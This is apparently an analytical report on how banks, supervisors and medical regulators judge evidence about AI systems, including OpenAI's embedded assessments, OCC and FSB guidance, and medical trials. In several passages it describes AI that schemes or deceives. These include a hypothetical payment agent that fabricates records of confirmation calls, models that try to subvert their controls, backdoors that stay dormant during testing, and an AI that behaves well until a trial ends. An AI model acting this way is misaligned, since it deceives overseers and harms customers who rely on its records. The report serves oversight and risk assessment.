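A bank cannot work out from the six reports how often such incidents happen, as OpenAI acknowledged. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. No court has tested that number yet, but the difference between six reports and 80 alleged incidents is a reason to ask a supplier for its whole incident log instead of a selection, along with its criteria for including a case.

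### The first embedded assessors

Until recently, third-party evaluators mostly tested a model from the outside, for a short time before release. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

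In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes OpenAI as linking these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord, which six technology companies signed in September, provides for an external auditor but is voluntary, so a customer cannot rely on it to compel an audit.

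Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Together these claims would make up a large part of a safety case against strategic misbehaviour. The third claim depends on the fourth, and the decline in Astra's monitorability makes the fourth harder to establish.

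METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will get six weeks of access, from early December 2026, to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and OpenAI's safety case documents. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

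Critics find the arrangement too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out things an outsider has not thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so a bank relying on those commitments would need other evidence that OpenAI keeps them.

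### Whether auditors who depend on suppliers will be lenient

An auditor who wants to work for a supplier again has a reason to be lenient. The simplest remedy is for somebody else to pay the auditor, and Transluce is accepting nothing from OpenAI except computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under these terms, an honest auditor could still miss a failure because the supplier denied access to the relevant model or employee.

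Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, quoted by thezvi, argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. They know the company from inside but are in dispute with it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes a similar complaint about the company's power to choose interviewees. The terms offer some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

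Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may make models safer, but a bank should give a clean report from such an adviser less weight than one from an auditor whose main duty is to outsiders.

For the invented bank, an audit that detects 60 per cent of faulty agents is worth paying for if refusal is the only alternative to full deployment. But if the auditor omits from its report more than about 37 per cent of the faults it finds, the effective detection rate falls below 38 per cent and the audit becomes worthless. Exclusions from the audit's scope lower the rate in the same way. The objection is therefore serious for clean reports but much weaker for adverse ones, because an auditor who fears losing a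 client has little reason to invent a fault.

### Whether the person who approves the case understands it

All this evidence reaches an executive who must approve the deployment. A written safety case once showed that at least its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that it no longer does, because organisations work under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent argument that nobody has thought through.

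One proposal is for the decision-maker to write a personal understanding statement, a small safety case for the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why the organisation framed the decision as it did. For each, the decision-maker must be able to explain the reasoning, predict the effects of a change, challenge the argument and revise it. Suggested exercises include defending the case without help from AI and finding the flaw in a plausible but illogical machine-written argument.

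The statement also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The bank's executive may not know how a scanner reconstructs triggers, but she can reasonably trust a specialist who does, provided she explains why she trusts them. If she does not know whether the auditor tested version 7 or version 6, she must find out or withhold approval.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working near people. The risk was scheming, and the company could draw on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. The company planned to withdraw the agent if it misbehaved, but the exercise raised questions about how long the response would take after detection, whether the agent would grow more capable in the meantime, and what would happen to code already in robots that customers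 had bought. The invented bank would have the same difficulty with payments it had already sent.

The researchers acted out the roles themselves and have not yet tried their tests of understanding on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether a high score leads to better decisions. An AI system could also end up drafting the statement. A bank can guard against that with little effort by having a colleague question the executive in person, describe an invented change to the evidence, and ask whether she would still sign.

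## What banks and their supervisors require

Banks have long had to rely on calculations that no single employee can fully check, such as the chance that a borrower will default. They control the danger through model risk management, a set of checks on the models behind those calculations. In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised their joint guidance on these checks. The regulators left AI agents out of the new guidance but told banks to use their existing risk practices to guide the controls on them. A bank that uses an AI agent for payments will therefore probably start from the same checks.

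### How banks manage model risk

A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for enough detail to show the risk of each model and of all of them together, since models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

The bank then judges each model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much business depends on the output) with its purpose. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. This step works well even when failures are hidden, because a bank can see how much money a system controls without knowing whether the system is sound.

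Validation examines whether the model performs as expected, generally before its first use. Reviewers assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what later happened. Through ongoing monitoring, they check whether its performance is declining as customers or markets change. The bank also needs "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get things changed.

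Outcomes analysis and monitoring assume that errors eventually show in the data. If a credit model predicts that 3 per cent of borrowers will default within two years and 5 per cent do, the bank knows the model is wrong, even if nobody can explain why. A backdoor that nobody has triggered gives no such signal. Neither does the hypothetical payment agent, because its log looks complete and few of its payments go astray.

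A review of conceptual soundness could in principle reveal a hidden failure before it causes a loss, but reviewers cannot follow the design of a large language model as they can follow a credit formula. The agencies accept that, for some models, comparing the results with those of another model may be more practical. That would expose an error that only one agent makes, but two agents built on the same underlying model might share a fault and make the same error. The agencies expect a bank to understand the design and performance of a model it buys, though they acknowledge that the bank may not receive the code, data or method.

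Effective challenge is more promising because an expert can object to an argument without waiting for a loss. A challenger at the invented bank could ask how the project team knows that anyone telephoned the payee, and insist on seeing the call records. The agencies also concede that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. When a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. These measures also suit an agent that nobody knows how to validate fully.

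### From SR 11-7 to "Super Intelligence"

For 15 years the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the revised guidance described above, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30bn in assets. They excluded generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for not following SR 26-2, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices.

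The OCC bulletin that accompanied the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the model risk booklet in the OCC's handbook. It announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to manage the risks the regulators had declined to discuss.

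The OCC issued its own framework for generative and agentic systems, Bulletin 2026-54, "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework", on 4 November 2026. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the title comes from Executive Order 14434, and the OCC now uses "Super Intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The term therefore covers ordinary chatbots and does not imply superhuman abilities.

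The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and added no new requirements for banks. According to Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks' Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and it says they should not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists 16 components, or topics for examiners, grouped under six pillars:

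- **Purpose:** what the system may do, and how the bank notices when its use drifts beyond that.
- **Risk:** how serious and how reversible its actions are.
- **Control:** safeguards such as human review, data governance and cybersecurity.
- **Oversight:** who answers for the system and what reaches the board.
- **Resilience:** whether the bank can detect, contain and repair a failure.
- **Assurance:** evidence that the controls work, from adversarial tests, audits and checks on suppliers.

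Parts of the framework apply directly to hidden failures. The OCC highlights systems that keep running while taking inappropriate actions, which an outage alarm would miss. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier changes it. The bank remains accountable even when the AI comes from a "fourth party", a company that supplies the bank's supplier but has no contract with the bank. The testing methods under assurance include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and using one language model to judge another.

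### Three uses in the OCC's tiers

The OCC gives examiners four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, is for tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy whose failure could affect customers or the bank's finances. Steptoe lists seven factors for choosing a tier: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well people can explain the system's outputs, and where the system came from. Technical sophistication does not determine the tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

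An internal drafting assistant therefore belongs in Tier 4, provided it has no access to customer data. Many useful assistants do have that access. The Financial Stability Board's consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a global bank whose AI platform helps staff prepare proposals for corporate clients and has cut preparation time by about half. Because the platform's work reaches clients, an examiner would have reason to put it in a higher tier.

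In assisted underwriting, the system recommends whether to accept an applicant and a person decides. The consequences for the applicant can be serious and the data are sensitive, but the system cannot act alone, so Tier 2 or Tier 3 seems reasonable. The choice between them depends on whether the person actually judges each recommendation. The FSB describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month, or roughly 190 every working day, for a preliminary underwriting assessment. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, down from one to three business days, and the underwriting team reviews it. The OCC expects reviewers to have the information, time and authority to reject the system's output, and a team that approves nearly everything may lack one of these.

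Outcomes analysis is also incomplete in underwriting, because a bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. A system that wrongly rejected creditworthy applicants from one group could still have a low default rate.

The payment agent clearly belongs in Tier 1 because it can send customers' money to the wrong account without anyone's approval, and the bank may not get the money back. The table applies the OCC's factors and suggested controls to all three uses. The OCC does not prescribe these combinations or assign fixed controls to any tier.

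| Use | Likely tier | Evidence an examiner might look for | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant for internal documents | 4 | An inventory entry and spot checks for accuracy | No customer data and no power to send anything |
| Assisted underwriting | 2 or 3 | Loan outcomes, tests for unfair treatment, and records of how often staff overrule the system | A person with enough time and authority decides each application |
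| Payment agent | 1 | Adversarial tests, independent challenge, outside records that confirm the agent's log, and a rehearsed recovery plan | Minimum access, a cap on the rate of payments, human approval for specified payments, and an off switch |

A system can change tier without any change to the model. If the bank let the drafting assistant email its letters to customers, the assistant could misstate a fee to thousands of them before anyone at the bank read one, so the bank would need new evidence.

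### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. It published 12 sound practices for AI on 15 October 2026, after consulting on a draft in June. Four cover governance across the whole institution, and eight cover individual uses of AI, from the first risk assessment to managing suppliers. In the draft, the FSB called the practices a menu and said they were not an international standard.

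In that draft, the FSB said that an agent may act wrongly because its goals differ from the firm's or because it has found a loophole in how it earns rewards, and that the error may appear only in live use. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The FSB considered it impractical for people to watch all these decisions as they happen, and it said that one misconception that weakens oversight is the belief that human involvement guarantees it will be effective.

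The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, explains that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the level of oversight should depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable a system is, and on how important and risky its use is.

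The invented bank's telephone rule was such a trigger, and it failed because the agent itself recorded whether anybody had made the call. The draft's example, reported in The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, was human approval for transactions above a certain size. That would help against a single large theft but not against theft through many small payments over time.

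The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel procedures to them. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July, had advised against that description. The final version instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A clerk who has handled 2,000 invoices carefully will probably be careful with the next unusual one, but a bank has less reason to expect that of an agent with the same record.

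PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report as warning that refusing AI could lead to "reduced competitiveness and diminished capacity to detect and manage cyber threats". The June draft gave fraud as another example. Groups that often disagree about regulation support this point. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed it on behalf of the industry, and Better Markets, which campaigns for financial reform, called it important in its *Response to Consultation*. In May, the OCC similarly said that AI makes fraud faster but that banks can also use AI to defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026).

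These arguments are strongest for AI that detects fraud or attacks, and much weaker for an agent that releases payments. The invented bank could use AI to flag suspicious invoices and have its clerks release payments. This would avoid most of the harm the FSB associates with not adopting AI.

### Supervisors in Britain and the euro area

European supervisors have so far concentrated on recovery from attacks. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report that relies largely on unnamed sources, UK supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank can restart from systems kept entirely separate from its main ones. UK authorities intend to work with the industry on this without introducing new requirements. The Bank of England declined to comment.

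The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, has added a section on frontier AI to its web page about operational resilience. According to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), the section covers FCA publications, guidance from other UK authorities and international developments.

In July the European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, including better back-up and recovery. According to a Reuters source, euro-area banks must also map where they and their suppliers use AI, and make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps.

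Most of this work prepares banks for outside attackers. A separate recovery system would help the hypothetical bank if its agent corrupted its records, but it would not reveal that the agent was fabricating confirmations. The ECB's map of dependencies is more relevant to hidden failure. If a fault were found in one supplier's model, a bank with such a map could quickly find every process that relied on that model.

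### What banks do in practice

Adoption is ahead of the guidance. The Standard reports a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29 per cent running pilots and 23 per cent further along. These figures do not show how many of the agents can move money. The FSB found that banks were making rapid progress with AI in operations and risk management but remained more cautious about using it for core financial decisions with customers.

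JPMorgan Chase gives the fullest account of a large bank's controls. It is adapting its governance to agents by limiting each one's access to what its task requires, defining which actions need human approval, and keeping the ability to stop an agent at any time. It says testing before deployment may not be enough for riskier uses, and recommends checking an agent's intermediate steps as well as its results. These checks would flag an agent that opens more customer records than its task requires, even if its answers were correct. The bank also suggests studying how often reviewers approve, change or override an agent's work, since a pattern of automatic approval may mean that the review has stopped working.

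JPMorgan Chase submitted the response to a public consultation, so it shows what the bank wants regulators to expect of it. The bank acknowledges that many of these practices are new and that the industry does not apply them uniformly.

The bank's risk appetite is easier to see in what it declines to do. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, described plans for 2026 to deploy agents that can work alone for hours. He considered agents that run for longer not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. This limits autonomy but does not express the limit as a probability or an amount of money.

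Guidance differs on whether a bank needs a separate risk appetite statement for AI. The FSB asks boards to align AI with the institution's risk appetite, and a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, interprets this as asking them to define an AI risk appetite. The OCC does not want banks to have to define one. A bank can satisfy both if its general limits are specific enough. The invented bank could not use "low appetite for operational loss" to decide whether to let the agent release payments without a cap, but it could use a maximum loss from any one fault.

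Khaleej Times reports that three US regulators, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, have asked large, mid-size and smaller banks what limits they place on AI agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. The regulators are still gathering information and have not told banks what to do.

They have also asked whether banks use Chinese-developed models. This matters for backdoors because a government could press a developer to plant one. But the developer's nationality is only a rough guide to that risk. Outsiders can poison training data too, and a bank can scan the files of an openly published Chinese model but not those of an American model it accesses through an API. Banks may also struggle to answer if a supplier has built its product on another company's model.

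### Whether flexible guidance is enough

Supporters of flexible guidance argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. GFMA asked the FSB to keep its advice principles-based and technology-neutral, and the American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation. The FSB's decision to drop its "synthetic employees" comparison after about four months supports this argument. If the draft had been a binding rule, banks might by then have built personnel procedures around that comparison.

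The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 suited predictable statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. It objects that the regulators removed the old framework without replacing it, even though examiners would keep asking questions. The article recalls that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label as guidance. The OCC's November framework partly answers the objection by showing national banks which topics examiners may raise, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

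Hidden failures make that gap more serious. Flexible guidance works best when banks and supervisors can learn from small losses and tighten controls before large ones occur. A backdoor or strategic misbehaviour may not cause small losses first, and each month without a detected problem strengthens the case for giving the agent more authority. Competition adds to the pressure to expand its use. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters that adoption often outpaces banks' ability to put controls in place.

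Supervisors could require a bank to state the largest loss one fault could cause, the chance of hidden failure it is accepting, its evidence for that figure, and who can stop the system. These requirements would still apply after the model changed, and an examiner could compare the answers from different banks. A detailed testing standard would not yet solve the problem of hidden failures, because nobody has measured how often any test exposes strategic misbehaviour. If supervisors made one test compulsory, banks might treat a pass as proof of safety.

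Bank supervisors cannot get some of the evidence by questioning only banks. JPMorgan Chase asked for policy expectations that would require suppliers to maintain minimum controls and share enough information with their customers. This would move some of the cost from banks to suppliers, so the bank has an interest in proposing it. It would probably help smaller banks more, because they have less power to negotiate such terms.

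## What hospitals, device makers and drug manufacturers require

A US bank can usually start using a model without its supervisor's approval, but a company generally needs a regulator's permission to sell a new drug or a high-risk medical device. The regulator weighs benefit against harm for a stated use, so it may accept severe side effects in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. Where possible, it relies on trials that assign treatment at random, which suit drugs partly because a drug cannot behave differently when someone is testing it.

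### Approving a bad drug or refusing a good one

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). In a trial of a given size, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. By convention, designers of drug trials limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5 per cent and aim for about an 80 per cent chance of approving an effective one.

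In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should apply the same 2.5 per cent limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug to every disease. They calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

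Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working paper with the same title, explain the method. They measure harm per patient on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Approving an ineffective drug costs 0.07, their estimate of the average harm from the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug costs as much as the disease itself, which they calculate as

severity = (D + Y) / (D + N)

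where D is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, N is the number of people living with it, and Y is the number of years they live with disability, weighted by how bad the disability is. The table gives some of the results.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on approving an ineffective drug | Best number of patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
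| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These harms also imply a break-even probability. If x is the chance, after the trial, that the drug does not work, approval does less expected harm than rejection when 0.07x is less than (1 − x) times the severity of the disease. This means x must be below about 42 per cent for prostate cancer but can be as high as 91 per cent for pancreatic cancer, because patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails.

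The model also includes the harm caused by delay. Each extra patient makes the trial longer, and everyone with the disease waits. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that adding 1,000 patients to each half of a trial does 4 per cent as much harm as rejecting an effective drug. This is one reason the best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer.

The percentages depend on some generous assumptions. The model assumes that an effective drug removes the whole burden of the disease, whereas many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. It also assumes that, before the trial, every drug is as likely to be effective as not, and that side effects do the same amount of harm for every drug. More realistic figures could change the limits a lot, but the limits would still depend on how badly patients need the treatment.

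A hospital can reason similarly about AI and accept weaker evidence where patients have no good alternative. But a looser limit accounts only for the chance that a trial gave a misleading result. The hospital has to account separately for the risk of a backdoor that was inactive throughout the trial.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening in Sweden has supplied some of the best evidence for any medical AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual practice. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

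*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

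A higher detection count does not rule out new kinds of missed cancer. If the AI gives a tumour a low score and the single radiologist overlooks it, the record shows a normal mammogram. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. These are a useful check because the tumour keeps growing whatever the screening record shows, and eventually the patient or a doctor notices it. In the invented bank, the telephone company's call records provide a similar check because the agent cannot write them.

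*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that criterion. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

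Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of the cancers that screening misses, because some tumours are invisible or do not exist at the time of screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31.1 per cent of them. The upper limit of the MASAI confidence interval is an 18 per cent rise in interval cancers. If the Swiss share applied in Sweden and all the extra cancers were visible at screening, that would be a 58 per cent rise in visible cancers that screening missed. The trial's best estimate was a fall in interval cancers, so this is unlikely, but meeting the 20 per cent margin for interval cancers does not rule out a larger rise in missed visible cancers.

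Even a trial of this size could miss a rare fault. If the AI hid every tumour in 1 per cent of women, perhaps those imaged on one unusual machine, about 530 women in the AI group would be affected. At most three or four additional cancers would go undetected, too few to stand out among roughly 82 interval cancers.

MASAI has a major advantage over laboratory tests of a system that might misbehave strategically. The AI read real patients' mammograms during routine screening, and the images contained no sign that researchers were watching. An AI with its own goals could still behave well until the trial ended if it could tell the date, though nothing suggests that a mammography system does this.

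The trial supports only the claim that this system helps radiologists read mammograms in this programme. At least one radiologist still read each image, so the result does not support letting AI read alone. It also offers little support for a chatbot that suggests diagnoses or an agent that orders tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI flags findings in images and researchers have run randomised trials. It treats open-ended reasoning separately, because there the clinician must turn unstructured information into a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A hospital would need a new trial for that use, and it would be harder to find a delayed check as good as interval cancers, because some wrong advice only slows recovery and nobody may trace the delay back to the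 chatbot.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic record systems, also sells them a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

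The first version became one of the most widely deployed models of its kind, but independent researchers later found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROC scores in these outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model's usefulness could therefore vary widely between hospitals.

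The model's weakness was ordinary inaccuracy, which a hospital could have measured by comparing past warnings with later diagnoses. But according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients. A missing alert is easy to overlook in daily work, because a doctor who recognises sepsis without it will treat the patient anyway.

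Epic released a second version in November 2022. The multicentre study tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROC scores between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied between institutions. The model also had a low positive predictive value, meaning that few of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so most warnings were likely to burden staff. A model can have a good AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms. If 5 per cent of patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80 per cent of them and 15 per cent of the others, only about 22 per cent of its alarms are correct.

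The second version's inputs include the medicines and procedures patients have already received. A high score may therefore partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion, in which case the warning is less useful than its accuracy suggests. A hospital can check this by counting only the warnings that arrive before treatment begins.

The Epic case is a reason not to treat wide adoption of a payment agent or a clinical chatbot as evidence that it is safe. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, but this added little evidence because each relied on someone else to have checked it.

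### Rules for medical devices

The FDA reviews AI that qualifies as a medical device before it goes on sale. Under one common route, a manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A possible backdoor in a learned model arguably raises a different question, because an older device with hand-written rules could not have acquired a backdoor from training data.

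The draft recommends that manufacturers manage risk throughout a device's life, from design to monitoring after sale, and covers subjects including data management, validation and cybersecurity. It is not binding, and the FDA has been slow to complete it. The FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and its device centre has put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of the guidance agenda.

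Rules on planned updates are more developed. In August 2025 the FDA issued a final version of its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A manufacturer can describe future changes to its AI model in such a plan and submit it with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, though some modifications still require one, according to Mondaq. This lets a manufacturer correct a fault quickly, but a hospital may then be using a different model from the one in the original trial.

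An update can improve a model's test results without reducing the harm that matters most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography system on past images. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, at 44.5 per cent compared with 45.0. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the Transpara system, so a hospital that installs a later version should not assume that the trial's results apply exactly.

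In the European Union, a medical AI system may have to satisfy two sets of rules. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains that device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, but the EU has delayed them, so for now most of the requirements come from the older device law.

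### Drug development and the draft Annex 22

Drug companies also use AI to analyse trial data and control production. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which include defining the context of use clearly and matching tests to the risk. The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* presents them as points for companies to consider. A separate FDA document on using AI in evidence for regulatory decisions was still a draft in March, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026).

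The law firm adds that US manufacturing rules do not mention AI specifically but still apply to it. The FDA seems willing to enforce them. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that an April 2026 warning letter devoted a subsection to inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing. IFPMA (2026), a paper from the international drug industry federation, notes that the FDA has made AI in manufacturing a priority.

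Europe has gone further with a proposed annex to its rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft *Annex 22*, which the European Commission published with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these critical uses, it allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

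The limit makes tests easier to repeat and ensures that a model does not change itself after passing them. It would not prevent every hidden failure, because a fixed model can still contain a backdoor.

Under the draft's "no decrease" rule, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The manufacturer must therefore first measure how well its staff do the job. The invented bank could do the same by measuring how often its clerks release payments wrongly. PIC/S also asks manufacturers to divide their test data into relevant subgroups, so that a good average does not hide a kind of case the model gets wrong.

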